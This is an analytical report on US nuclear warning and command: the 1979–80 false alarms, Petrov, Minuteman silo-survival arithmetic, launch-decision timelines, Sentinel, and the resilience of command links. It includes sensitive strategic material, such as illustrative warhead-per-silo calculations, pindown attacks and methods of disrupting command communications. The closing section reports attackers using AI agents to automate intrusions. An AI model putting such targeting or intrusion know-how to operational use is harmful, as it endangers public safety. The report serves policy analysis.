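The most convincing false attack came five weeks later, when displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. NORAD sent up ten fighters from three bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post took off from Maryland without the president or the defense secretary, and missile bases reportedly went on a low level of alert.

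The false data ran for three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to assess that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Newspapers at the time reported six minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. The satellites and radars had not detected any missiles.

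A popular explanation for the false alarm, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander reported that after four months of work, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. The commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

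A separate test computer could have prevented the incident. NORAD had asked for one, but officials turned the request down for lack of funds. A separate test facility opened in September 1980, and Congress's auditors at the GAO expected it to prevent test data from reaching the live system again (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*).

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and complained privately to Carter on November 14. He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told top US leaders about it at the time. Washington replied that the complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He was also disturbed by American complacency about false alerts, which he believed were not rare.

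### A real launch from the Kuriles, March 1980

On the evening of March 14, 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces launched missiles from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, during training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but the computers' estimate of where one missile might land covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., and at 9:32 the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. The conference ended five minutes later, once officers had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference but judged it prudent. The number of missiles is uncertain because Odom counted two and the senators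 counted four.

The launches were real, so a second sensor would not have prevented this alarm. A few more minutes of tracking resolved it. SAC had acted two minutes before the conference began.

### A failing chip, June 1980

A single faulty chip, worth 46 cents, caused three false alarms in the following months. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed 2, 200, or 2,020 missiles.

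The first failure, on May 28, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, when a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. The number rose within seconds and soon reached 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes SAC had nonetheless sent its crews to their bombers to start engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter the sequence in the U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

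- Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there opened a missile display conference. The screens then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, the Pentagon ended a threat assessment conference. SAC stood down a minute later.

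Duty officers had doubted the data from the start. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher-level conference triggered further precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

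NORAD staff could not see the problem because their own screens received data by a different route. They had no display of what they were sending to everyone else.

On June 6 they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred at 3:38 p.m. A software change made after June 3 should have caught the error but did not. SAC crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's airborne command post stayed where it was this time and that there was no threat assessment conference.

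NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, in most circumstances, first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

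A story about Brzezinski probably belongs to June 3. Former CIA director Robert Gates writes in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 9, 1979, while Daryl Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour fits June better, and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced. However, Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, so his account may combine the two incidents.

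### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's control center south of Moscow, judged the warning false and reported it that way. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

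The evidence for Petrov's reasoning is much thinner than the American evidence. It comes mainly from interviews he gave years later, not from memoranda written the same week. The best-known part is his remark that people do not start a war with "only five missiles", which appears in Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). He also said he distrusted the new system and had no confirmation from ground radars.

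The remark about five missiles is an argument about how an enemy would behave, not about the sensor. It happened to lead to the right conclusion in 1983, but the same reasoning would not have helped on November 9, 1979, when the displays showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected. The missing radar confirmation was a better reason for doubt because it did not depend on the size of the apparent attack.

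### Did the checks work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was never close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. The American cases support this conclusion. Under the procedures of the time, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have led straight to a missile attack conference, and none took place. Brown also assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action, but he did not have the same confidence in the computers. The U.S. Defense Department memorandum calls the situation "very serious".

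Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, is less reassured. He argues that nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the system's design was at fault. The details support this objection. NORAD ran tests on a live warning computer, used the attack format for routine messages and could not see what it was sending. Blair adds that plans to launch under attack, which became part of US war planning in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was real.

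It is harder to say how much low tension helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits it with making operators skeptical in November 1979. It cannot be the whole explanation, because officers also rejected the data in June 1980, when relations were much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But there was no military confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis in either month. The June errors were also unusually easy to recognize because different screens showed different numbers, which would not happen in a real attack.

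The false attack of November 1979 was harder to dismiss because it looked realistic, and NORAD needed eight minutes to rule it out. On Blair's timeline, a president could already have received the call by then. The Brzezinski story, if accurate, suggests a related weakness, since the president's adviser was preparing to recommend retaliation based on a warning that the duty officers already doubted.

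Skepticism also has risks. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning.

Good evidence shows that the checks on launching weapons worked every time. The safeguards against moving forces on false data were much weaker, because SAC's procedures deliberately called for precautions before anyone had judged whether a warning was real. This was defensible as long as Moscow either did not notice the movements or did not react to them. When reporters asked Pentagon officials in 1980 whether an American false alert could set off a Soviet alert, and so on in a chain reaction, one official could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

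## Minuteman silos and the time available for a decision

A president who learns of an incoming attack has little time to decide, mainly because any Minuteman III missile still in its silo when the warheads land will probably be lost. The Air Force has tried to make these missiles as hard to destroy as possible, but it cannot remove the incentive to launch them before they are hit.

### How the force is laid out

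The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota each have 150 silos and 15 underground launch control centers. Each center has a crew on duty around the clock and is connected to ten silos by hardened cables. Fifty silos are empty because of the New START arms treaty with Russia. Nearly all the missiles are on day-to-day alert. Davis (2026) reports in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that 98 percent are mission capable.

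Minuteman silos are hardened, so a warhead has to explode close to one to destroy it, and they are far enough apart that the same explosion would not destroy a neighboring silo. An attacker therefore needs at least one warhead for every silo. Northrop Grumman (2026), which is building the replacement missile, says the system covers more than 32,000 square miles in five states. The average is about 70 square miles per silo, although the actual spacing varies.

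Any two of a squadron's five crews can launch all its missiles, so the 45 launch control centers are a harder target than their small number, compared with 450 silos, might suggest. If an attack destroyed three of a squadron's centers, the two remaining crews could take over the other three crews' missiles, provided the links still worked.

If all five centers are lost, the Navy's E-6B command aircraft can send launch commands to the silos by radio, as Hays describes. Under the military instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained, staff grade this radio link as fully satisfactory if its connection rate over a year reaches 99 percent and unacceptable if the rate is below 96 percent. The actual scores are secret.

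### How many silos would survive

The probability that one warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at is k. It must account for every way the attack can fail, including a missile that breaks down, a warhead that misses and a silo that withstands the blast. USSTRATCOM calculates a similar figure for its own weapons by multiplying the probability that a weapon arrives by the probability that it then does the required damage.

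A silo survives only if every warhead aimed at it fails. If n warheads are aimed at it, each has probability k of destroying it, and their failures are independent, the silo survives with probability (1 − k)^n. With k = 0.8 and n = 2, that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 16 of 400 missiles would survive. The table gives the average number of survivors for other values. The values of k are illustrative, not estimates of what Russian or Chinese warheads can do.

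| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo (k) | One warhead per silo | Two per silo | Three per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 160 | 64 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

Targeting each loaded silo with two warheads would require 800 warheads, or 900 if the attacker cannot tell which silos are empty. At k = 0.8, adding a third warhead per loaded silo would require another 400 warheads and destroy only about 13 more missiles.

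The result depends heavily on the assumption that warheads fail independently. If the 20 percent failure rate came entirely from missiles breaking down, and both warheads for a silo traveled on the same missile, they would succeed or fail together, and 80 Minuteman missiles would survive instead of 16. An attacker can avoid this by targeting each silo with warheads from different missiles. "Fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys another on its way in, is harder to avoid.

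American planners assigned an average of 1.67 Minuteman missiles to each target because some were bound to fail, according to a 1960s Air Force memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on launch-on-warning (2019). The main targets were about 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other places that planners wanted to destroy quickly.

### Why this creates pressure to launch early

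In the illustrative case, a president who waits for the warheads to land loses 384 of 400 missiles, while one who launches in time loses none because the warheads hit empty silos. Officials have called this a "use or lose" choice. Nobody can recall a Minuteman after launch, so acting on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

Submarines at sea reduce the pressure to launch quickly because they would survive an attack on the silos. A president who waits can still retaliate, and any attacker has to expect that. During the Nixon administration, some people argued that vulnerable silos might not be a serious liability as long as submarines could threaten Soviet cities.

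The argument for saving the silo-based missiles therefore depends on what they are for. Minuteman missiles can be fired sooner than submarine missiles, so planners have valued them for targets they want to hit fast. But if an enemy has already launched its missiles, a fast strike on their silos would hit empty silos. Minuteman would be more useful against forces the enemy had held back. Submarines are enough for simple retaliation.

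### The time budget

The table combines published estimates into a rough breakdown of the time available. It uses Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack and applies the same schedule to a submarine attack, although staff would certainly try to move faster in that case. Times are in minutes after the enemy's launch.

| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast | Source of the estimate |
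|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes, possibly much less | Congressional Research Service; Hays |
| Detection by satellite | Minute 1 | Minute 1 | Blair |
| NORAD and USSTRATCOM report their confidence | By minute 4 | By minute 4 | Blair |
| Conference call and briefing on options | Done by minute 10 | Done by minute 10 | Blair |
| Sending the order | About 1 minute | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
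| Crews launch | 2 to 3 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes | Blair |
| From decision to missiles at high altitude | About 7 minutes in total | About 7 minutes in total | RAND study, 1975 |
| **Left for deliberation** | **13 to 17 minutes** | **2 minutes at most** | Subtraction |

The higher figures allow three minutes after the decision, on the assumption that missiles only have to leave their silos before the warheads land. The lower figures use the seven minutes that analysts at RAND, a research organization that works for the US military, allowed for the missiles to reach high altitude.

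Even 13 minutes is more than the "less than ten" that some analysts give the president. Waiting for radar could explain much of the difference. A president who waits until minute 15, the latest time Blair gives for the northern radars to detect the missiles, has 8 to 12 minutes left.

Estimates of the time crews need also differ. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, once estimated that a crew took 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, and that other decoding and transmission took another four. That would leave the president five minutes after the briefing. Blair told the National Security Archive that the crew's part took three minutes at most and that the longer figure may have been a 1960s standard. His account is more credible for the early 1970s, when he was a launch officer.

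A submarine attack can leave no time for a decision. In 1981 Pentagon analysts considered a case in which US forces were already on high alert and attacks on the command system began 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The alert had made more weapons ready, but it did not give the president time to order their use.

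In 1968 SAC planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine-launched warheads would explode above the missile fields to keep Minuteman missiles from taking off. These warheads would not have to destroy the silos, because slower, more accurate land-based missiles could then arrive while the American missiles were still in the ground.

### What saving two minutes would add

Faster processing is one of the main benefits expected of AI in warning systems. If it saved two minutes, the time for deliberation in a Russian missile attack would grow from 13–17 minutes to 15–19 minutes. In the 15-minute submarine case, it would grow from at most two minutes to at most four, a large relative gain but still very little time. In the 3.5-minute case, the order would probably still come too late.

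The value of saving two minutes also depends on which step the software speeds up. Faster analysis of satellite data would bring the president onto the call earlier, but the incoming missiles would not rise above the radar horizon any sooner, so the extra time would come before radar could confirm the warning. Saving two minutes in sending the order would be more valuable, because it would push back the deadline for a decision and give the president more time after confirmation.

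Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. This would be a benefit only if officials used the time to deliberate, and they could instead use it to reach the same decision sooner.

### Launch under attack and ride-out

Ride-out means absorbing the attack before deciding how to respond. Its main advantage is that a false warning cannot cause a launch, because no warheads would land. The president also learns more about the size of the attack and its targets. However, the United States would lose most of its silo-based missiles and possibly some of the people and communication links needed to give an order.

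Launch under attack means launching before the warheads land, at least in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's Cold War definition. They made no distinction between this and "launch on warning". Other authors do:

- Hays calls a launch before any detonation "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations.
- Blair reports that SAC used "launch under attack" for a delayed response by commanders who held advance authority to use nuclear weapons. They had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction.
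- The RAND analysts wrote of "launch under attack assessment", which required better information than satellite warning alone.

A false alarm on a computer screen could lead to a launch under the Joint Chiefs' definition. That could hardly happen under Hays's definition, because someone would have to report a nuclear explosion that had not happened.

### Doubts and defenses inside the government

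Officials argued about launching on warning for two decades before it became a formal option. In 1960 analysts for the National Security Council doubted that US doctrine would ever allow the launch of missiles that nobody could call back "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes of warning was enough to hold an emergency conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. But according to a witness, he later told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

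Supporters mostly defended the capability as a deterrent. Harold Brown, who later became President Carter's defense secretary, wrote in 1970 that it would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Soviet planners could not count on destroying missiles that might already have been launched. The RAND analysts also wanted the United States to have the capability, but they advised against announcing it as policy because they did not think the survival of the missiles was important enough to justify committing the country to launching them.

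False warnings were the most obvious objection. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, said that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator and one of the more hawkish officials of the period, thought that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he also feared that vulnerable silos might one day force Washington into it. The McDonnell Douglas analysts were much more confident, calling the chance of two different kinds of sensor giving matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". That may be fair for the sensors, but faults in the computers behind them, such as those of 1979 and 1980, can also cause false warnings.

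Pentagon analysts raised a different objection in 1978, that the president and every possible successor would have to know the warning system thoroughly and be ready to decide almost at once. They wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They accepted that the capability to retaliate this quickly might strengthen deterrence, but rejected relying on it to keep the missile force effective.

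The option entered the war plan anyway, on October 1, 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles alone. Odom, the White House military assistant who took the false-warning calls described earlier, wanted it removed. He argued in a memorandum that the warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also pointed out that the planned targets included empty Soviet silos, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads sent in a larger strike a few minutes later. Planners kept the option despite his advice, and in the 1980s they expanded it to include bombers and submarines.

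President Reagan's 1981 guidance was meant to keep the deterrent effect of launch on warning without committing the United States to launch. It stated that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but called for keeping Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do. George W. Bush and Barack Obama later criticized the reliance on fast launch, but neither ended it as president.

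Deterrence is a stronger argument for being able to launch on warning than for doing it. An attacker needs only to believe that the missiles might be launched in time, and the president can still decide to wait. But keeping the capability credible means building procedures around speed. Blair recalled practicing launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before it was a formal option in the war plan. A president who preferred to wait would have to resist a process designed to produce a decision before the warheads landed.

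### Sentinel in late 2026

The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile called Sentinel. This would not remove the time pressure, because Sentinel will also sit in fixed silos. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to build 450 new silos, one for each existing silo, with up to 120 on land it does not yet own. The Air Force began a new environmental review in October 2026.

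Sentinel is late and far over budget. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original estimate as about $77.7 billion, and GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) puts the cost at $141 billion or more. The Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development in July 2024 and ordered a restructuring. According to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*, the Pentagon may renew that approval in December 2026, and the first test flight is due in June 2027. The Air Force expects the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s.

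The launch control system will change more than the basing. According to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, citing Northrop Grumman, the plan includes 24 launch control centers, three command posts for the missile wings and about 8,000 kilometers of optical fiber. The 24 centers would replace 45, so each would cover about 19 silos on average instead of ten. An attacker would have fewer crews to eliminate, so the ability to launch would depend more on the network and on airborne launch control. The company's figures do not show how many crews would have to agree to a launch.

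The Air Force will have to run Minuteman and Sentinel side by side for years while keeping enough missiles on alert to meet USSTRATCOM's requirements. It plans to assign each launch officer to only one system, and officials told GAO that they would need 19 percent more of these officers in the busiest year. Having two separate systems could offer some protection, because a flaw in Sentinel's software would not necessarily affect Minuteman. But the same presidential order would have to go through two sets of equipment and procedures, and a crew trained on one system may be unable to replace a crew on the other.

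GAO found that Sentinel's software was behind schedule, with its design still unfinished in early 2026, and that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the transition from Minuteman to Sentinel. If delays continue, Minuteman may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The missiles are holding up well, but the Air Force is less sure about the aging ground electronics, and spare parts for test flights could run short after 2030.

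## Keeping command links working under cyber, drone and other attack

A president cannot use a missile that is ready to launch if the order cannot reach its crew. Cold War planners expected the Soviet Union to exploit this. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, many war games and SAC studies began with a nuclear salvo against Washington and explosions high above Nebraska, where SAC had its headquarters, to knock out electric power and telephones. The United States could then have launched only an uncoordinated counterattack with a damaged force.

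The links also have to keep working after the first order. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2024) lists "enduring control of surviving forces" as one of the system's four functions. A president needs the links for longest when waiting until after an attack to respond, or when trying to end a war.

### Backups and the failures they answer

*Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero, 2019) describes two layers of communications. The "thick line" serves the president and commanders every day and during a crisis. The "thin line" is a smaller set of links that should keep them connected through a nuclear attack.

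Duplicate command posts protect against the loss of a headquarters. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's command center, staff at USSTRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska or inside Raven Rock, a hollowed-out mountain in Pennsylvania, could take over. These sites are vulnerable because they can't move. Hays points out that many cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one coordinated attack or natural disaster could damage several together. The military may also have command posts that move by road, but very little about them is public.

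Aircraft protect against the loss of all the fixed sites, because an attacker cannot easily aim a missile at a plane in flight. The E-4B is for the president, the defense secretary and their staffs. The E-6B carries a general or admiral with a battle staff of about 20, relays messages to submarines and can send launch commands to the missile silos. Using one aircraft for all three jobs is economical, but losing the E-6Bs would weaken all three. Both types need runways, tanker aircraft and safe airspace.

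Hardening protects against electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can drive damaging currents through wires and electronics. A high-altitude explosion can do this across a large part of a continent. Engineers shield critical equipment and install surge protectors. They cannot harden everything the network depends on because, as Cortino and Murphy note, the network uses commercial as well as government infrastructure.

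A nuclear explosion also disturbs the atmosphere that radio signals pass through. The effect depends heavily on frequency, which is the main reason for using several radio bands. Guerrero identifies four kinds of link in the thin line.

| Link | Path | Effect of a nuclear attack | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Copper and fiber-optic cable | EMP or strikes on fixed sites could disable key points | The sites cannot move |
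| Ultra-high-frequency radio | Straight line between stations | Blacked out during the attack, highly available afterwards | Short range |
| Extremely-high-frequency satellite | Through satellites in orbit | Blackouts of a few minutes | As little as 75 bits per second under stress |
| Very-low- and low-frequency radio | Along the ground, for hundreds or thousands of miles | Unaffected in above-ground nuclear tests | One-way and very slow |

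The low data rates matter less than they might seem. If an emergency action message has about 150 characters, at eight bits each, it takes 16 seconds to send at 75 bits per second. A link too slow for a conference call or a radar picture can still carry an order. A satellite blackout of a few minutes is more serious, because it could use up much of the time a president has left to launch before the warheads land. It would matter little if the president had decided to ride out the attack.

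Submarines need the low-frequency link because seawater blocks most radio signals. If the shore transmitters are gone, an E-6B can unreel a very long wire antenna and broadcast from the air. Guerrero cites an older Navy article that reported connectivity above 99.99 percent for Trident missile submarines and said that none on alert had ever missed an exercise launch order. This excellent record comes from a period when nobody was attacking the transmitters.

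Exercises let people practice taking over from a lost command post. In USSTRATCOM's annual exercise, Global Thunder, headquarters staff and the crews of bombers, missiles and submarines rehearse together. The exercise can reveal a confusing procedure or a radio that doesn't work, but it cannot reproduce EMP, a burning headquarters or the deaths of colleagues. A foreign intelligence service may also find it hard to tell an exercise from preparations for a real attack, as Able Archer showed in 1983.

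No one can test the whole system under the conditions it was built for. Cortino and Murphy report that experts often question whether the links described as survivable would survive an attack.

### Four links and one shared fault

Backups help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four links has a 20 percent chance of failing in an attack, and any one of them can carry the order. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625.

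Suppose that 5 of those 20 percentage points come from a single fault that disables every link at once. Let p be the chance that a given link fails for any reason, and c the chance of the shared fault. If the shared fault does not occur, each link fails for its own reasons with probability q = (p − c)/(1 − c), which is about 0.158 here. The chance of losing all n links is then c + (1 − c)qⁿ, or about 5.1 percent for four links. Each link is as reliable as before, but losing all four is about 32 times as likely.

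The table gives the chance of losing every link when each one fails 20 percent of the time. The figures are illustrative and do not describe real equipment.

| Chance of a shared fault | Two links | Four links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% (every failure is shared) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a 5 percent shared fault, adding a fifth link barely reduces the risk, while lowering the shared fault to 1 percent removes more than three-quarters of it.

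The four thin-line links do well on this test physically, since a blast that cuts a cable does not affect a low-frequency radio wave. But they could share faults that arise before transmission, because the same command center may compose the message for every link, using the same software and codes. The faulty chip of June 1980 was a fault of this sort, and better telephone lines would still have delivered its false numbers.

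### What modernization changes

The Air Force is replacing its nuclear forces "from delivery platforms to the command, control, and communications" architecture, as Gebara (2026) told Congress. Cortino and Murphy list the main changes in NC3:

- The Navy expects the E-130J to start replacing the E-6B in the late 2020s.
- The Air Force plans to have the E-4C, its successor to the E-4B, in operation in the mid to late 2030s.
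- The Space Force is developing new infrared warning satellites, and new communications satellites to take over from the current Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) constellation.

The less visible change is the move from isolated, often analog equipment to digital networks. The old equipment has a security advantage because an intruder cannot reach a machine that isn't connected to anything else. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon increasingly relies on internet-like networks and digital services that it may not have tested for every kind of wartime damage. Hays worries most about the connections between old and new systems, which could let in malicious software or false signals. Those connections will exist for many years because the replacements arrive at different times.

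Digital networks also have the advantage that they can route messages around damage. Guerrero compares three layouts. In a hub network, all traffic passes through one central site, so losing that site cuts everyone off. In a ring, each site passes messages to its neighbors, so two breaks split the network. In a mobile ad hoc network, every radio can relay for every other, and the network reassembles itself when some are lost, but each radio must use part of its capacity to keep track of the others. When the Pentagon tested one version for ordinary troops, evaluators found that it had poor range and used too much power.

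Satellites involve a similar trade-off. General John Hyten, then head of USSTRATCOM, called the current infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" because there are only a few of them and each is very valuable. The Pentagon is responding by spreading sensors over many smaller satellites in different orbits and making more use of commercial ones, so that an attacker would have to destroy far more of them. However, satellites running the same software can share the same flaw, so greater numbers protect well against missiles but much less well against software faults. Some of the new systems may also contribute to nuclear warning without having passed nuclear certification.

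Modern software exposes its users to attacks on its suppliers. In 2026, attackers compromised customers of a commercial backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and gained access to more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts downstream. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the figure to the FBI. Nothing suggests that NC3 was among the victims, but the case shows how a weakness at one supplier can expose thousands of separate systems. According to Joint Base San Antonio, Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads USSTRATCOM, gave the Senate a list of challenges in March 2026: supply chains, cyber threats, anti-satellite weapons, contested radio frequencies and new enemy missiles.

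### Entanglement

The AEHF satellites meet the nuclear standard, but Hays notes that they mainly carry conventional military traffic. Secure satellite links are so expensive that the Pentagon lets conventional forces use them too. Guerrero adds that the landlines dedicated to nuclear command look like any other military or commercial network. An enemy trying only to disrupt a conventional campaign could therefore damage nuclear command as well, perhaps without knowing it.

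This is called entanglement, and the physicist James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment is a leading scholar of its dangers. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) call a war between nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but imaginable, and argue that new technology is making such a war more likely to turn nuclear. Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement*, from the same year, describes how this could happen. In one scenario, China is losing conventional missiles to American defenses, so it attacks the infrared satellites that help those defenses locate the missiles. The same satellites provide warning of nuclear attack. Washington might conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Washington might also read the attack correctly and still feel pressure to act, because each lost satellite would reduce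 its ability to limit the damage if a nuclear war came later.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review tried to deter such attacks by threatening to consider a nuclear response. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called this the wrong solution to the right problem. But a threat can deter only an attacker who knows which satellites it covers, and Guerrero expects countries to find it hard to signal that they are using a shared system for nuclear command. Russia's published nuclear doctrine contains a similar threat against attacks on important sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. Russian and Chinese military communications satellites also serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so American commanders could make the same mistake with them.

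Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions would make an attack easier to interpret. An enemy could disable the conventional satellites and leave the nuclear ones alone, and any strike on the nuclear ones would clearly be an attack on nuclear command. But separation means paying for two constellations, and an enemy would know which satellites to hit in a first strike. Sharing satellites may also discourage attacks on conventional links if the attacker fears escalation, but this relies on the attacker's caution, and the consequences of misjudging it would be worst in a severe crisis. Separation looks better for warning satellites in particular, because losing them leaves a president less able to tell whether an attack is under way.

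### How trouble on the links reaches an alert decision

An attack on NC3 can be dangerous without causing a weapon launch. It could affect an alert decision by cutting links, putting false reports into the system, or convincing officials that an enemy is preparing to strike.

The historical record has examples of the first two. When an overheated motor cut SAC's lines to NORAD and Thule in the early 1960s, SAC alerted its bases because an attack would also have silenced those lines. The clearest examples of false reports are those caused by test data in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. All three incidents were accidents, but a deliberate attack with the same symptoms would have looked much the same to a duty officer.

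There is no well-documented public case in which the United States raised its nuclear alert level because it had found an intruder in NC3. The concern that this could happen is inferred from how intrusions work. A spy who wants to read messages and a saboteur who wants to block them may use the same way in, and the defender often cannot tell them apart until something stops working. Officials who could investigate for weeks in peacetime might assume sabotage within hours during a crisis.

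### AI-assisted intrusion

Attackers began using AI agents on a large scale in 2026. One widely used tool, ARTEX, connects a language model to hacking software and lets the model carry out successive stages of an intrusion. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against sectors including government and defense. It said some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

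The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, followed with a warning on November 30. It had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA judged that the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but change neither the attackers' techniques nor the weaknesses they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On December 5 the FBI publicly warned of AI-assisted campaigns, running since at least October, in which people had only a limited role. The targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

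A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. China denies it. The CIA system was unclassified and used to study public information. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI has not publicly connected ARTEX to these breaches.

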